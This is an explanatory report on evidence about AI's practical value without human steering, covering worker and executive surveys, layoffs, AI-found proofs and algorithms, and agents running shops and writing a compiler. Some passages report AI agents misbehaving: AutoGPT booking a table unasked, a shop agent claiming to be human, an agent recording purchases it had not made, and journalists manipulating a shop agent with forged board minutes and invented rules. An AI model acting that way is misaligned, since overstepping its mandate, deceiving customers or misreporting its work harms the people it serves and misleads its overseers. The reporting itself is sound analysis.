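App stores and bookshops provide evidence about AI output that is put on sale. Most work inside firms is not sold this way, so much of the evidence about it comes from asking workers and managers. Many workers report saving hours every week, but about nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's productivity.

### How much work people think AI could do alone

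In its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked a random sample of Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share they expected it to handle in 12 months. People chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic then linked the answers to records of how each person had used Claude in May and June and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people.

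Almost six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The respondents were not typical workers. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US employees, and only 12 per cent were women. The sample also probably left out people who had tried Claude and found it useless, since they were unlikely to have had five sessions in a few weeks.

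People with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and knowledge of the situation. The gap between experienced and new workers may reflect knowledge that is hard to put into a request, or it may be that junior jobs contain more of the tasks that AI does well.

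People who handed whole tasks to Claude more often also thought AI could do more of their work. Anthropic offers two explanations, that delegating teaches people what AI can do and that people who already believe in it delegate more. The answers are opinions about what AI could do, and some come from people who have seldom given it a whole task.

### Time saved, hours and pay

In Anthropic's survey, 86 per cent of respondents said that AI had made them faster, and 69 per cent said it had improved the quality of their work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares answers like these with official records. In November and December 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to take the paper's survey, and about 25,000 completed it. Everyone invited worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots looked useful, including accounting, teaching and software development.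 The survey predates coding agents such as Claude Code, so its results are a baseline for chatbots.

People who said that chatbots saved them time estimated from memory how much they saved on days when they used one, choosing under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or more than an hour. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3 per cent, about an hour in a 37-hour week.

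The researchers then followed monthly pay and recorded hours to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but the gap predated ChatGPT. Since then, pay and hours had changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large savings showed no change.

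Workers may still have saved time, since a clerk on a monthly salary who finishes one letter early and starts another has the same pay and recorded hours as before. Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85 per cent of users moved the time they saved to other tasks, though the questionnaire asked what people would expect to do if AI saved them time.

Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. About 8 per cent of users had new kinds of task in workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with about 17 per cent where the employer encouraged their use, supplied them or trained staff. The researchers classed 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks people described as reviewing AI output or checking that its use was ethical and lawful, and another 26 per cent as fitting AI into the workplace, for instance by writing rules for its use. So even chatbots created human work in both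 verification and integration. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work because of chatbots, mostly in watching for and responding to pupils' use of AI.

Later surveys report far larger savings. BCG (2026), a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 8,989 regular users, and 52 per cent said AI saved them at least eight hours a week. The share was 42 per cent among frontline office staff and 60 per cent among leaders. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week, roughly seven times the Danish average. Better AI and BCG's decision to include only regular users could each explain part of the difference. The rest may be error, since workers can overestimate or underestimate the time they save. The experienced developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, while the freelancers in the Copilot experiment underestimated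 their gain.

### Poor AI work that colleagues must repair

When workers don't check what AI produces, the job can fall to their colleagues. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells workplace coaching, coined the word "workslop" for AI-made content that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task, Fortune (2025) reported. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 self-described American desk workers, giving them the definition but not the word. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40 per cent had received such work in the past month. Each instance took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with, and the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per worker.

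Most of that cost is not due to AI. Liebscher told AB Magazine that people in the survey spent about 20 minutes more on each instance than they would have if the sender had not used AI, so they would have spent about 96 minutes on it anyway. If the $186 covers all the time, AI accounts for about $32 of it. A sender who saved an hour by using AI would still have saved the firm 40 minutes overall, after subtracting the recipient's extra 20. The 20 minutes is a guess, since recipients had to imagine a version that the sender never wrote.

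A newer survey suggests that managers are more likely than other staff to have to fix colleagues' AI-assisted work. In April 2026, the research platform Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 US workers recruited through the online panel Prolific (*AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*). The Miami Herald's *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds* reports that 57 per cent of managers had had to fix or redo work from colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38 per cent of non-managers.

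Managers see more people's work, which alone could produce this gap. If one colleague in 20 hands over bad AI work, someone who receives work from three colleagues has a 14 per cent chance of getting some, and someone who receives it from ten has a 40 per cent chance. The figures also don't show how often people repaired the work or how long the repairs took.

Neither survey supports the middle version of the claim, that AI output has value only when a person steers or repairs it. People remember the reports they had to rewrite, but they may never learn that AI wrote a colleague's good report, and neither survey counted such reports.

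### What executives see

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey of companies in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mostly through central banks. They asked how adopting AI had affected their company's number of employees and "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years, and what effect the executives expected over the next three. The possible answers were no effect, or an increase or decrease of either less than or more than 5 per cent.

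| Effect of AI on | Past three years, average | Reported no effect | Next three years, average | Expect no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +0.29% | 89% | +1.4% | 60% |
| Number of employees | About zero | Over 90% | −0.7% | 63% |

About 3,000 US employees answered the same questions in December 2025. They expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2 per cent.

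Yotzov and colleagues calculated the averages by counting every small effect as 2.5 per cent and every large one as 7.5 per cent. An executive could easily miss a gain of 1 per cent, because prices and demand also move sales per employee. If every firm that reported no effect had gained 1 per cent, the average would be about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.29.

Even large time savings may not increase sales. If 20 of the furniture maker's 100 employees each save two hours a week, the firm gains 40 hours out of 4,000, or 1 per cent. If colleagues spend ten of those hours fixing bad AI work, the gain falls to 30 hours, or 0.75 per cent. The firm still sells the same number of benches unless somebody uses those 30 hours to make or sell more. The finance director can therefore report no effect on sales while all 20 employees report saving time, and both be right.

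A second survey is more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and highly skilled services. Executives expected the gains to strengthen during 2026. The survey covered 734 senior financial executives at US companies, according to the researchers' column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The two surveys may not conflict, since the four-country survey also found an average effect above zero.

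Surveys differ even on how many firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78 per cent of US firms did in November 2025, but the Census Bureau's figure was 18 per cent in December 2025 and 25.0 per cent a year later, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed picked from a list of technologies that included robotics and image-making, while the Census Bureau asks about AI in any business function. Yotzov and colleagues also weighted US firms by their number of employees, and large firms use AI more. If nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms use AI but 55 per cent of employees work for one that does.

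The executives' list did not include agents. A company counts as an AI user whether one person there asks a chatbot to polish emails or its agents process invoices all night, so the figures can't show how many firms let AI work unattended.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Layoffs seem to be stronger evidence, because a company that replaces people with AI must expect the AI to work without them. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had announced and attributed to AI. The count leaves out firms that stopped hiring or did not replace people who left. This omission may be large, because British firms that expected AI to reduce their staff told Yotzov and colleagues that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

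Other layoffs probably don't belong in the count. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies the reasons employers give for layoffs, recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. A change in what AI can do can't explain a 97 per cent drop in five months, so the count must depend heavily on when large companies restructure and how they explain it. Companies may also cite AI when they cut jobs to pay for data centres, even if no AI does the work of the people dismissed. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that AI was taking the money for those jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves.

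Goldman separately estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected US industries as of June. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the bank as saying in August that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Danish records give reason for caution about attributing even these losses to AI use. In Denmark, as in the United States, early-career jobs had declined in several of the exposed occupations by the end of 2024, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy, or firms that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, may explain the decline.

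### National productivity

If AI were doing a great deal of useful work, output per hour should eventually rise across whole economies, but economists disagree widely about how much. Yotzov and colleagues cite two estimates. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI alone could add 1.5 percentage points a year, about 16 per cent over the decade. Only part of the gap arises because Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which leaves out the effect of giving workers more equipment, while Goldman's is for labour productivity, which includes it.

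The executives' answers imply a contribution of about 0.1 per cent a year so far. An effect that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in the economy in national statistics.

Building AI infrastructure also affects these statistics. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP, and data-centre construction jobs are 319,000 above trend, according to Goldman's figures in Lichtenberg's article. This spending counts as output whether or not anybody gets useful work from the computers, so faster growth during the boom is weak evidence that AI is useful.

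Slow productivity growth would be weak evidence that AI isn't useful. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Later research describes a "J-curve", in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity because firms spend time on training and reorganisation that brings benefits only years later. Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish workplaces may be at that early stage, because many of the new tasks involve fitting AI into existing work.

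Even a clear rise in output per hour would not show whether people or AI directed the work, and neither does a shorter task time in an experiment. Payrolls, executives' answers and the national accounts could all look the same whether employees spent the day correcting an AI assistant or agents did the extra work unattended.

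## Cases from mathematics and science

The history of a single discovery can sometimes show who directed the work, which surveys and payroll records cannot. In 2026 AI systems produced several results that specialists had sought for years, so the value of the output is hard to deny. People disagree about who supplied the ideas and the direction. Most of the accounts come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the systems and benefit from impressive stories.

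### How a computer checks a proof

Most of these results are proofs, and a computer can check a proof written in enough detail. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that software has checked step by step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Many mathematicians write such proofs in Lean, a programming language built for the purpose. Lean replaces most human verification because an AI system can submit attempts until a proof passes, and nobody has to read the failures.

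Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one the mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, since an AI could prove the easy statement and people might believe it had proved the hard one.

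The post sets out questions to ask about any AI-written proof. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within a day of the proof's release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what was meant? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library |
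| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs confirmed the match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own checker and several others accepted it |

Only the first question needs mathematical judgement, and people had answered it before the proof existed. The proof is 17 million lines long, so one person reading a line every five seconds would need almost 12 years of full-time work to read it. The statement adds only a few lines to Mathlib's existing definitions. Under the chaining model, a longer chain takes no longer to check, and that is nearly true here.

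In other cases, checking the statement can be hard. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the writer at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. For roughly 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "Lean code" could easily assume so.

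The same method works on software. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). People needed 20 person-years to verify one operating-system kernel, seL4. One of Claude's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs or other kinds of failure. A person who relies on the library still has to notice those limits, though that is much less work than writing the proof.

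### An algorithm found with no human input

The satisfiability problem asks whether some combination of true and false values for n variables makes a logical expression true. In 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is already about a million billion for 50 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no method can do fundamentally better. In the worst case, every algorithm would need at least about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains how satisfiability relates to the hypothesis.

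An algorithm refutes the hypothesis if its exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, going from 100 variables to 10,000 would raise it only from 10 to 100. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows slowly enough. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, producing 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

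The middle version of the claim, that AI output has value only when a person steers the work or repairs the result, fails here because people improved the write-up but not the idea. The weak version still holds, because something set the model to work on a problem that people had already recognised as important. Anthropic does not say what the model had been asked to do.

OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, the same day as Anthropic. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's models wrote the Lean proof, and other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed paper. Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, but copies of one model could all miss the same mismatch between the code and the paper, so a human reader is useful for that comparison. Szeider made the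 comparison for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean version establishes a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem, though still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

Voss (2026) wrote in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Impagliazzo and Paturi had begun reviewing OpenAI's result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

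Neither algorithm will speed up any real computation. Voss reports that Anthropic's is faster than trying every combination only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Their value is theoretical, because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis. The algorithms therefore have no practical value in the ordinary sense, but this is not because people had to steer the AI.

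### Two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic has described two attempts with Claude in which people gave very different kinds of help.

In the earlier attempt, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to it. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". The agents did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new bound related to the function's zeros. They also searched for counterexamples, looked through 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again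 from scratch. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined it.

Sumner's messages contained no mathematics, so they were hardly direction in the usual sense, but they may still have mattered. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, and a person decided to continue after 650 failures.

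The later attempt involved an expert, Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account, which runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he had little mastery of the advanced theory in the last part of the argument, and he released the proof before he understood much of the mathematics around it. A person chose the problem and steered the approach, Claude worked out much of the rest, and Lean checked the result.

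The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, and that many people on social media wrongly thought it had. Claude's failure in the first attempt, when nobody guided the mathematics, is consistent with this, but that attempt was much shorter and may have used a weaker model. Measuring Alpöge's contribution would require running the same model for the same six weeks without him. His steering was clearly valuable, which fits the middle version, but the 3-SAT algorithm shows that such steering isn't always necessary.

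Choosing the problem may have been his most important contribution. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent. An AI that chose problems by their apparent odds of success would probably have picked a different one.

Marcus also points out that the proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics written by hundreds of people or more over several years. Like the work of designing a calculator, that work was shared and not done for this particular proof. His argument is stronger as a warning about other fields. Medicine and business have nothing like Lean, and success in mathematics is a poor guide to how AI will do where its work is harder to check.

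People also have to understand a proof before they can learn much from it. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running independent checks on all 175,187 files, with Claude Code's help, and finding no errors. Rubinstein is also using AI systems to write a guide that people can read. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages but still relied on 13 intermediate statements that it did not prove. By 25 November there was a Lean version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Mathematicians who had proved theorems by assuming the hypothesis can now use those theorems without waiting for an explanation of the proof. Work on identifying the new ideas and where else they apply has barely begun.

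AI was also not the only possible route to a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo had shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge announced his proof, but it was still unfinished at the time of the announcement.

### Ten thousand agents and a disputed method

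The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Hales lists the theorem among those that people or machines have formalised.

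Nobody could have steered the 10,000 agents individually, since one person working for all 88 hours would have had about 32 seconds for each. But someone who chose the method beforehand could have influenced all of them, and the dispute is about where the method came from.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on a related proof with Alpöge. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The ideas could also have reached OpenAI through its products. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the mathematicians had used Codex for months, including with unpublished drafts. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not access that data. In its first account, however, it could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use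 had helped to improve its models. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts in the two months before the result could not have influenced the model. Popular AI found no evidence that the model was trained on the private work.

If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea and the agents did the rest. The human contribution would then be a very good specification, which the middle version does not count as steering. If OpenAI is right, the agents worked out the method from what was already public. In either case, 88 hours of machine work turned an approach into a complete proof.

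The origin of the idea matters more for credit, but even Buckmaster and Alpöge had developed their work partly with Codex. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, blowup with no outside force, also produced with heavy use of AI.

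### When experts or a laboratory must do the checking

People can judge a cryptographic attack more easily than a 17-million-line proof. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the key's strength. For a key with 128 bits of strength, this cuts an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, less than a billion billionth of the original.

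HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They had more reason than anyone to look for a flaw in the attack, so their withdrawal is better evidence that it works than Anthropic's announcement. The attack was useful because it came before anyone had deployed HAWK. It is less clear how much the researcher steered the work, since 60 hours with one person could include anything from occasional approval to constant discussion.

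Biology has no quick check of either kind. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown in early October. A computer can find a pattern in DNA that looks like a useful enzyme, but somebody has to make the enzyme in a laboratory and see what it does.

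Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. The match could also be a coincidence, because the enzyme exists in nature and two separate searches can find it. If Mestre is right, people narrowed the search and the case is weaker evidence of autonomy, although 950 agents still did the searching.

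*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviews systems that automate parts of research, mostly in computing. It cites A-Lab, which used robots to synthesise dozens of inorganic compounds, though critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. It also describes a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones.

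### The runs that nobody hears about

Companies publish their successes and seldom describe failed runs. Anthropic's report of 650 failed ideas is an exception, but even then, Anthropic published it because something eventually worked. This selective reporting affects some conclusions much more than others.

Selective reporting does not affect whether a proof accepted by Lean is correct, however many failed attempts went unreported. For that kind of work, one good case is therefore enough to refute the strong claim that AI output has no practical value without substantial human labour. Selective reporting does affect estimates of how often AI succeeds and how much computation a success takes. Suppose the 3-SAT run was one of 100 equally long runs on different hard problems, and the other 99 produced nothing. Counting the failed runs, the one success would have taken 1.4 billion tokens, not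 14 million. OpenAI's 722 papers likewise show how many results the company chose to release, but not how many problems its models tried.

In experimental science, selecting which results to report can also make a false result look true. If agents test 1,000 useless enzymes and the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of them, about 50 will look like discoveries. A company that published only those could describe each one accurately and still mislead readers, who would also need to know that the rest had failed.

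Of the 24 AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported any check that their findings were new. Ding and colleagues warn that some of their classifications are rough, because two people reading the same paper did not always agree on how autonomous a system was or how its developers had chosen the results.

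Selection can also hide human direction. If researchers start 50 runs with different instructions, read the results and publish the best, people did much of the work of finding the answer, even though each run may have had no human input. When Lean filters the results, nobody has to read the failures, so "no human input" can describe the whole search as well as the winning run. Without such a check, people have to find the bad results themselves, sometimes after publication. Three of OpenAI's papers that came without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

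## Cases from software and business, including hidden human labour

A computer can check a proof, but a business has no equally easy way to find out whether an agent has done a job properly. This helped give early agents a reputation as novelties. AutoGPT was the first agent that many people tried. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 split it into steps, carry them out and revise the plan as it went. By default the user approved each step, but could switch approval off.

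About a month later, New Atlas' *The insane promise* tested AutoGPT on several jobs. In the most successful, a search for campfire songs, AutoGPT collected five songs with lyrics and chords, then started again and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything. The writer stopped it after 94 requests to GPT-4, which cost about 45 cents. As a birthday-card designer, AutoGPT ran for ten minutes and returned the greeting the writer had supplied, plus three short bullet points. A search for technology stories got stuck in a loop almost at once. The writer had yet to see AutoGPT finish a job and stop, and a user quoted by Analytics India Magazine said it had completed none of the tasks they set.

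The song sheets were nearly good enough to use, but AutoGPT had no reliable test of when the job was done. It could also do more than its user wanted. Clayton O'Dell, a computer-science student, asked it to find a well-rated restaurant in Lyon with a free table for two. O'Dell writes in The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* that it switched search engines when the first results were poor, then booked a table without being asked. O'Dell was impressed but deleted the program out of caution.

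### Agents that run shops

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In the first month or so, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

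For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent new software tools and instructions. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The new instructions required it to look up prices and delivery times before promising anything, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

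Adding a second AI as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive turned down over 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots.

People still stocked the shelves and approved purchases, because the agent had no way to pay by itself. They also stepped in when it made bad decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract setting the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

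The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the shop for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern's account, reprinted by To Vima, describes nearly 70 journalists negotiating with the agent. One sent more than 140 messages before the agent declared a free-for-all, and another got it to set every price to zero by inventing a company rule. The agent also bought a PlayStation and a live fish and gave them away, and its losses soon passed $1,000. A newer model with an AI chief executive resisted for a while, but gave in when a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending all for-profit sales.

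An ordinary vending machine would have avoided these problems because customers can't argue with it. Argamon (2026), in *Autonomous or Assistive Intelligence?*, adds that people haggle more with a bot, because it is less embarrassing, and test what they can get away with. The paper concludes that designers should have AI propose actions and people approve them. That is a sensible precaution against customers like these, but the journalists were trying to break the system, so the trial is a poor guide to how it would handle ordinary customers.

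By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that the vending machine in Anthropic's office ran so well it had become "a bit boring", and that people could hardly do better. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked another of the firm's agents to buy supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel paper, the kind of trick that had worked in November. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* confirms that the office machine was still operating. Petersson's assessment of its performance is less independent, because Andon Labs sells its expertise in such agents.

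Larger AI-run businesses have done worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent based on Claude, which chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By September, $60,000 of its $100,000 budget was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so five months' rent would account for almost all of that amount, before wages or stock.

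In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed and carried out the dismissal. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, called Luna a "decent manager" but told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored its instructions because following them would have left the sales floor empty.

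Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the same firm's café in Stockholm, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini, took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Some of that spending went on opening costs. The agent arranged the electricity, permits and job advertisements, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a few staff. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Andon Labs attributes the glove order to the agent's limited memory, which makes it lose track of earlier orders.

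The word "novelty" fits these businesses best. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna itself produced, acknowledges that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI and that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. SFGate's reporter found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon in September.

### Large programs with little typing

Agents have done much better at writing software, which can be easier to check, than at running a shop. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler, which turns code written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple loop in which each agent picked a task, marked it as taken so no other agent would start on it, did the work and moved on to the next. The result could compile the Linux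 operating-system kernel for three kinds of processor.

In the same month, OpenAI described a product that its engineers had built without writing any code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) says the product had daily users inside the company and testers outside it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex agents reproduced bugs, proposed fixes and checked them, while engineers supplied prompts and feedback.

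| | Anthropic's compiler | OpenAI's product |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | About a million lines |
| Duration | Two weeks | Five months |
| People | One researcher, with some help | Three engineers, later seven |
| Reported cost or saving | Just under $20,000 for the AI | About a tenth of the time by hand |
| Main human work | Tests and working environment | Prompts, feedback and working environment |

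Carlini put most of his effort into the harness, including its tests. When the agents worked on compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes, because the kernel either works as a whole or doesn't. Carlini therefore had the harness use GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler for a random selection. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the agent could pass more files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug.

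The part of a harness that people write before the agents start is specification, but Carlini wrote much of this one later. Carlini watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to prevent them, and when new features began to break old ones, added an automatic check that blocked such changes. This was steering, even though Carlini changed the tests and did not correct the agents directly. It took far less attention than replying to each agent, because one new test corrected all 16 and kept working afterwards. A harness left unchanged after the start would be closer to pure specification, but the compiler project did not work that way.

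The result depended on the model as well as the harness. Carlini had set the same project for earlier models. Most could barely produce a working compiler, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project. Opus 4.6's compiler could compile Linux. But it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults and mostly failed, because the fixes kept breaking other things.

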